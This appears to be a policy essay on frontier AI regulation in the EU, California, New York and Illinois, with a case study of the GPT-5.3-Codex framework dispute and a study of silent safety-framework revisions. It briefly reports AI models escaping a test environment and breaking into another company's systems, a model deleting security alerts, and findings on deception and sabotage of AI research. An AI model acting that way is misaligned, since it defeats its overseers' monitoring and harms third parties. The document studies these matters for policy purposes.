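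An obvious complaint is that the public sees little of this documentation. Buyers cannot use the form to compare two models, and journalists checking a developer's claims about biological risk have no right to see the Model Report. A developer must publish a summary only if publication is "necessary", and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter answered their critics only in general terms, in a statement published with it. They wrote that the work had involved difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They did not list the constraints, but the Act contains at least two. It does not require providers to publish test results, and it binds the authorities to confidentiality. A voluntary code on how to comply with the Act could hardly create a broad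 right to see the reports.

Confidentiality may even encourage testing. In the models of disclosure discussed earlier, firms avoid tests because buyers punish bad results. A bad result that only the AI Office sees loses a company fewer sales, although it can still delay a launch or lead to an investigation. The Code also allows some findings to become public. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless the similar-model exemption applies, and must not retaliate if evaluators who follow certain rules publish what they find. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

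But if the public cannot read the reports, safety depends on the officials who can. The drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They also wanted the Commission to pay more and hire faster, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had done. They warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments.

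Critics can also point to the word "appropriate", which appears throughout the safety chapter. Signatories must choose appropriate tests, safeguards and risk limits. Latham & Watkins notes that the Code gives companies leeway by leaving some questions open, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and adds that this will often require at least the state of the art, so a company cannot call a test appropriate merely because it is cheap. Flexible wording also allows for better methods, while a fixed list of tests from 2025 would already be out of date. The drafters recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

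This answer works better for test methods than for decisions about release. Experts can often agree that one test is more thorough than another. They have no comparable standard for how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable, so one signatory might release a model that gives usable help 1 percent of the time and another might refuse. Both could give reasons, and the Code sets no numerical limit that would settle the disagreement.

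Companies complain more about cost. Latham & Watkins expects the safety chapter to involve significant administrative work, but says good documentation may help a provider defend itself against claims for damages. That partly answers the fear that a documented danger will become evidence against the company. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the company did after it found the danger.

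Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Code as the joint work of the people it affects and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The chapter limits the burden by letting companies cover closely related models in one report and reuse earlier assessments that are still valid, and by letting smaller companies give less detail.

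The drafters also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter. Four weeks of testing and a long report are a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing power. But the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or give providers a fast way to show that a model is well behind the frontier. Otherwise, smaller companies would have to follow rules meant for the leading developers, and the AI Office would have hundreds of Model Reports to read.

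## California's transparency reports and the New York and Illinois laws

In the EU, a developer sends its safety report to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on their own websites but does not specify which tests they must run. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's law also requires a yearly audit.

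### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have created a state board to oversee the rules and required outside audits of compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis, *SB 53*. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

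Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. Newsom accepted that safety rules were necessary but wanted them to rest on evidence, so he asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group.

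*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Because developers know the most about their own models, the state would let them design their safety practices but require them to disclose what they do and find. Governments and independent experts would then check those disclosures.

The experts supported disclosure with the example of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Those companies had done the research, so a duty to disclose would have exposed it, but it would have exposed nothing at a company that had done no research, the case that worried Polinsky and Shavell. But the experts also stressed independent evaluation. They noted that a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

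In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a similar law. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a system card summarising their tests, results and safeguards. It would also make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework. That month Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include the experts' findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

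Anthropic then supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed, and that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure work.

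The bill lost several provisions before it passed in September 2025. To meet its opponents' concerns, legislators:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers
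- let developers send summaries of risks from internal use to the state in confidence instead of publishing them
- removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers

The loss of the audits matters most for testing, since an auditor could have checked whether a developer ran the tests it described. The change for contractors makes this worse, because SB 53 protects a developer's own risk staff if they report that it dropped a promised test, but doesn't protect an outside red-teamer who does the same.

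### What the statute requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and refined with another 3 × 10²⁵ would therefore exceed the threshold. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

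The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The definition also leaves out much of what the EU's Code covers, such as manipulation of large populations.

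California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report has seven entries: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A start-up could complete these in half a page without having tested the model. They resemble the short fact sheet that Perault proposed for start-ups.

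Large developers must add summaries of four things:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their frontier AI framework
2. the results of those assessments
3. the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators
4. the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with the third item by reporting that it used none. The report is due only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders, and sharing it mainly for evaluation does not count as release. External evaluators can therefore test a model for months before the developer has to publish the report.

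The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses third parties, how it reviews the evidence before release and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also explain when the developer considers a model "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, which gives the developer some influence over how often it has to report. Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

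**Redactions.** A developer may remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. For example, a developer could publish the share of dangerous requests its model answered in a biological test but withhold the requests themselves.

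No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a developer should not be fined for honestly reporting a test result that later proves wrong.

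The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation was. Grounds include failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement and failing to follow its framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

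These are small sums for the companies concerned. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or around $10 million for the cheapest models covered. The EU's maximum fines are also far higher.

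### How a promised test becomes compulsory

SB 53 does not name any tests. The Assembly committee told legislators that the bill set no particular standards for disclosure and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Any duty to run a particular test comes from the developer's own framework, whose commitments Kodama and Chen describe as legally binding.

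Consider two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch. Alder promises in its framework to test its model before each release with 300 requests for help with dangerous laboratory procedures, give an external evaluator four weeks to repeat the test, and hold back the model if more than 2 percent of the answers are usable. Birch promises in its framework to assess biological risk with methods it considers appropriate and to involve third parties where useful.

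Shortly before launching new models, both companies learn that a rival is about to release one. Each cuts its biological assessment to 50 requests, which its own staff run in two days. The staff find no usable answers, and both companies release their models on schedule.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Has it broken its framework? | Yes: it ran too few requests and used no external evaluator | Probably not |
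| Possible fine | Up to $1 million per violation | None for the short test |
| What must its report include? | A summary of the short test, the result and the lack of outside evaluators | The same |
| What may it not claim? | That it followed its framework | That it tested more thoroughly than it did |

The short test gives weak assurance at both companies. A model that gives usable help 2 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of giving none in 50 independent requests, and about a 0.2 percent chance of giving none in 300. Both companies have taken the same risk with public safety, but only the one that had promised to be careful has broken the law.

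Alder's lawyers would have good reason to suggest copying Birch's wording. The company could still run all 300 requests when it had time, but it would no longer be liable if it didn't. It would have to publish and justify the change, and journalists might notice that a number had disappeared. The statute gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework but leaves unclear whether the old promise remains binding in the meantime. If the old promise is not binding during that period, Alder could weaken its framework a week before launch and explain the change three weeks after launch.

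The size of the fine affects both the pressure to test and the pressure to make vague promises. If waiting four weeks for the external evaluator would cost Alder $20 million in sales, a fine of $1 million or $2 million would not make waiting worthwhile, even if Alder were certain to be caught. A fine that small, by itself, also gives Alder little reason to delete the promise. A larger fine would make developers keep their promises more reliably, but also make them more cautious about what they promise. Legislators could avoid this trade-off by setting a minimum standard of testing that applies regardless of what a developer promises.

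Reputation may matter more than money at present. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and help people who sue it over something else. But precise promises also carry more of this risk than vague ones. In the first alleged breach, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, critics relied on the wording of a published framework.

Several things limit how vague a framework can become. The law requires developers to describe their approach to all ten subjects, and the Attorney General could argue that a page of generalities does not describe anything. Companies that have signed the EU's Code need a detailed framework for the AI Office anyway, and may find it awkward to show Californians a much weaker one. Some developers will also want to advertise their care. One with a strong testing programme can distinguish itself from Birch by making a binding promise,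 since a rival that does not test would risk a penalty for making the same promise.

That last incentive resembles unraveling, and it depends on readers noticing the difference between 300 requests and "appropriate methods". Most customers will not notice it, because they will never read a framework.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stronger than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI preferred this version to California's law because it would give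 the state recourse against companies that failed to protect the public, regardless of what those companies had promised.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing it on December 19, 2025, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment repeals and replaces the entire 2025 text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews reports that the final terms require less of developers than the legislature had wanted and closely follow California's. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' competing wish for stronger rules.

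New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could still affect testing. Kodama and Chen note that New York requires developers to write more detailed frameworks. The more detail a company has to give about how it assesses risk, the harder it is to use Birch's wording. Pozza and colleagues explain that the act also lets a new state office make rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers.

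Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and a significant step beyond the other two, because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but the audits start a year later (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). California had also planned to require audits, starting two years later than Illinois, but dropped the idea.

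| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published framework | Ten subjects, yearly review | More detailed than California's, yearly review | Required, yearly update |
| Transparency report with a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who chooses the risk tests | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from January 1, 2028, for large developers |

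LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the other duties in the Illinois act, which follow California's closely. Developers must publish a framework that covers risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and internal use, and must summarise their risk assessments in a report before releasing a model. New York and Illinois also require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

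Lawyers and scholars disagree about how well the laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, thinks the three states have deliberately coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding the audit. For documentation, the Center's view is more convincing, because the laws share most of their definitions and a developer could probably write one framework and one report for all three. The developer would then have to meet New York's level of detail in all three states.

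The center also suggests that the three laws are making American regulation more like the EU's AI Act. That is true of documentation but much less so of testing, because none of the three states has an equivalent of the EU's standards for how good a test must be.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits. A compliance auditor compares what a company did with what the law and the company's own framework required, which is different from testing the model for danger.

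At Alder, an auditor could ask for the records of the 300 requests, find only 50 and report a breach that nobody outside the company would otherwise have discovered. At Birch, the same auditor would find a policy of using appropriate methods, a record of a two-day test and a manager's note that the method was appropriate. Birch would pass unless the auditor were allowed to question the manager's judgement. Audits therefore make companies much more likely to keep precise promises, but also give them more reason to avoid making any. Audits would do more for safety if combined with New York's detailed frameworks, or with rules that let the auditor judge whether a test was good enough.

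An audit can also come too late to prevent harm. Suppose Alder releases its model in February and its auditor arrives in November. By then, people have used the model for nine months, and Alder may have replaced it. Expecting an audit can still change how Alder behaves in February, if it thinks the auditor will check what it did.

### Verification and cost

John Bailey reviewed the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A 2025 statute that listed particular tests might already require some that every new model passes, and omit tests for dangers that have appeared since.

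That is a good argument against listing tests in a statute, but it does not justify having no standard. The EU's Code sets a standard and lets the methods change. The drawback of this flexibility is that someone has to judge whether a test is good enough, and California has not given anyone that job.

The Carnegie Endowment published a longer study in November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), to guide states in carrying out such laws. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The study notes that since SB 53 passed, AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, so some risks that were hypothetical in 2025 are now documented.

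Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They want California to strengthen the system of people and organisations that evaluate AI models, and to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. If California accepts a framework like Birch's in the first years, it will be harder to insist on the detail in Alder's later.

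The study is well informed, but its writers are not detached observers. One of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. Given these ties, it is notable that the writers, too, think the state needs to do more to verify what companies tell it.

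They write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify developers' claims, but SB 53 gives them little power to do so. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The Attorney General can sue, and could obtain test records in the course of a case. Employees who assess risk can report a broken promise without losing their jobs. But unlike the European Commission and the AI Office, no agency has the power under SB 53 to test a model or to routinely demand the records behind a transparency report. If Alder cut its test, the state would probably learn of it from Alder's own report, an employee or a journalist.

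The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to the cost of even these limited duties. In a joint letter, they complained that a company could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They overstated the danger, since $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. They argued more persuasively that the law should depend on how risky a model is and not on how much its developer earns, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size.

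California's law probably adds little documentation work for the leading developers. Anthropic wrote that it already published a safety policy and comprehensive system cards, and the law lets a system card serve as the transparency report. A company that had never written such documents would have to start, but it would have to describe its risk assessments only if its revenue were above $500 million.

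Audits are a new expense, and there is less evidence on their value. In a comparison of the California and New York bills, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that compulsory audits would bring inflexible costs without improving safety. It added that the EU's Code lets developers choose internal assessments instead of external ones, but the Code allows this only under its two exceptions to external testing.

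Anthropic and OpenAI, which will both pay for audits, do not seem to share CCIA's view. Both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). They may believe that audits will make their models safer, or they may prefer one more state law to something stricter. They can also afford an auditor more easily than a rival that has just crossed the revenue threshold.

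Beyond Illinois, California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One pitfall in Illinois is that the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient about what counts as an appropriate test.

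## GPT-5.3-Codex and the promises in a published framework

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can work through long programming tasks. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own frontier AI framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

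Both sides accepted that OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough to meet the "High" level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks, so OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the rating as a precaution. On one benchmark, a set of simulated networks to break into, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two sides disagreed about which safeguards the rating triggered.

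### Two readings of one table

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists, for each danger level, the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

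The Midas Project relied on that column, which does not mention autonomy. OpenAI relied on the column about risk, where the passage on models that evade the company's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines this capability as carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said its "intended meaning" was to require the safeguards only for a model with both high cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy.

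OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and only the risk that mentions autonomy in that row clearly calls for misalignment safeguards. A model that can break into a computer but loses track of its task after a few steps is also less likely to escape its developer's monitoring.

The critics' reading still fits the text better. The safeguards column includes conditions, such as "for external deployment" beside the safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI could have added autonomy as another. A separate table, on risks that OpenAI understood less well, already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If OpenAI's reading is right, the cybersecurity row largely repeats that rule.

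Zach Stein-Perlman had understood the row as the critics did in April 2025, long before the dispute. His post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, though he added "probably". In February 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

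On either reading, OpenAI's position depended on how well it had tested GPT-5.3-Codex for autonomy. The framework lists several ways to argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement with evidence that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have had to present that evidence in a safeguards report to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. On OpenAI's reading, the same evidence meant that it did not need the safeguards at all.

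### What a proxy test can rule out

A proxy test measures something easy to test in place of the ability that matters. OpenAI cannot test a model by letting it attack a real company for several days, so it sets shorter tasks and draws conclusions from the scores. Under the Preparedness Framework, each automated proxy should have an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that signals a model may have reached a danger level.

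OpenAI had such thresholds for cybersecurity. For long-range autonomy, it conceded in the system card that it had neither robust tests nor a robust threshold and "had to lean on proxy evaluations (e.g. TerminalBench)". Ten months earlier, OpenAI had said it was working on advanced tests for this ability.

Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on version 2.0, up from 64 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had not published a threshold, so outsiders could not tell what score would have changed its mind.

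Performance on short tasks is a poor predictor of performance on long ones because small error rates compound. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, and any mistake ends the attempt. On a test of 20 steps, they would succeed 82 and 98 percent of the time. Over 1,000 steps, they would succeed 0.004 and 37 percent of the time. Real models can notice and repair their mistakes, an ability that a short test may barely measure.

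The best evidence in OpenAI's favor came from an external evaluator. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. The model often found a plausible way in, but lost track of the attack in later stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. These scenarios are closer to the framework's definition of autonomy than Terminal-Bench is.

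Other evidence pointed the opposite way:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- A developer ran the model without interruption for about 25 hours to build a design tool, according to OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*.
- In one simulated network, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by accident and then fixed the flaw.

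None of this settles the matter, because a model can work for a day on a well-specified job without being able to run an attack. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which offers another proxy for autonomy, similarly cautions that its "time horizon" measures how long a task takes a human expert, not how long a model can work alone. METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its results on February 20, fifteen days after the model's release.

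The evidence neither established nor ruled out that the model had long-range autonomy. Apollo Research tested the model and found low rates of covert deception but a greater ability to sabotage AI research. It cautioned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's case for omitting the safeguards relied partly on such an argument.

Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI could not rule out dangerous autonomy, it should have assumed the model had it, as it did with cybersecurity. The framework does not state such a rule for autonomy, but the difference in treatment is hard to defend. OpenAI took precautions on cybersecurity, where it had good tests and was still unsure, yet it treated much weaker tests of autonomy as a reason not to require more. It did monitor its own staff's use of the model, but this monitoring could not stop harm in time, and OpenAI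 admitted that it would not be adequate for a safeguards report.

A promise that applies only when a test finds a dangerous ability gives a developer a reason not to improve the test, much as a duty to disclose does in Polinsky and Shavell's model. On its reading of the framework, OpenAI benefited from the delay in its autonomy tests, though nothing suggests that it delayed them on purpose. A rule that required the safeguards until a developer had ruled out autonomy would give developers a reason to improve the tests.

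Outsiders could make these arguments because OpenAI had published its promise, its rating and the weaknesses of its tests. But OpenAI itself had written the promise, chosen the tests and judged the results. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard because it lets a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and change it as needed. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, noted that the company was in trouble partly because it had made good commitments and been honest about its tests.

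### After the complaint

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. She returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026) and reported no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex. Unless the office brings a case, outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint, is still examining it or never took it up.

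OpenAI had promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

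The new document makes High cybersecurity capability the second of three tiers and describes it in almost the same words, but lists no safeguards for it. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations" for all the risks it covers. It also has tiers for loss of control, which include autonomy and the ability to evade monitoring, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. It has no equivalent of the disputed line about misalignment safeguards. In the earlier example of two developers, OpenAI's legal framework now looks more like Birch's promise to use appropriate methods than Alder's promise of 300 requests.

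The complaint may have had nothing to do with this change, since OpenAI needed a document that met both California's and the EU's requirements. The new framework also adds a section on harmful manipulation and a commitment to publish a changelog. The Preparedness Framework remains public, so OpenAI could still face legal trouble if it misled people about catastrophic risk by claiming to follow it. But a critic trying to show a breach of the official framework would now have less precise wording to cite.

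OpenAI did change its tests, but for a different stated reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The incident involved later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, but it shows that OpenAI had only about five months after the dispute to develop a reliable test before the question became urgent.

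In August OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still listed only two labelled versions, a beta and the April 2025 text that contains the disputed table.

### Changes that developers do not announce

SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify a materially changed framework within 30 days, but it does not require them to list the changes. Zhu measured how much a reader would miss by relying on the developer's own account of a revision.

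Zhu collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers, together with their changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, or if it affected who had to act or what the developer would disclose.

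Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were by xAI, which published none. The table shows how well the accounts covered the material changes.

| | All eight revisions | OpenAI's 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes | 392 | 42 |
| Account identifies the change and its direction | 140 (36%) | 18 (43%) |
| Account mentions only the commitment or its general subject | 134 (34%) | 14 (33%) |
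| Account does not mention it | 118 (30%) | 10 (24%) |

Zhu's main figure, that 64 percent of material changes are "silent", uses a broad definition that combines the last two rows. The narrower definition gives 30 percent. On the broader definition, OpenAI had the lowest rate of any developer, at 57 percent, and Microsoft had the highest, at 86 percent.

Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the broader definition, developers made 70 percent of these changes silently, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In the beta version of its framework, for example, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The 2025 version keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items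 in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

These figures involve a lot of judgement. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did the checks, although their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Two of the models mostly agreed with Zhu about what had changed, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced it fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the main figure from 64 to 49 percent. An incomplete changelog does not prove that a company meant to hide anything.

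The study found no sign that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. The silent share was 60 percent in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five completed after, but eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy would be enough. Anthropic published one for a revision with five material changes, and the copy showed all five, while the company's written summaries left out two.

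A list of that kind would have shown what happened to OpenAI's promise on outside access. It would not have covered the note about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI did not change the framework's text and instead explained in a system card what it had meant. SB 53 required no new version if that explanation is right, since the promise never changed. But if critics are right that OpenAI narrowed a binding promise on the day it released the model, the company arguably had 30 days to publish a revised framework.

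## Published safety reports before and after the duties began

Until recently, no law required developers to publish safety reports like the one critics used to challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, and some developers didn't publish them. If the new duties have had an effect, reports on models released since August 2025 should differ from earlier ones in when they appear, which risks they cover and how much they reveal about the tests.

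### Cards that nobody had to write

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, has long encouraged them to attach a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found that 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had cards. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers then used software to search the cards for keywords that mark the standard sections.

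| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 26.9 percent of the evaluation sections contained results, or about 4 percent of all the model cards, though some developers may have put results under other headings. Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which they already knew. Model-building software automatically wrote 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact.

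The time it takes to write a card does not explain the gaps. A Hugging Face employee, who was also one of the researchers, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. A serious safety test takes longer than that, so a developer that has not tested its model would have to do far more work to fill in the evaluation section. After the detailed cards were added, weekly downloads of the 42 models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models.

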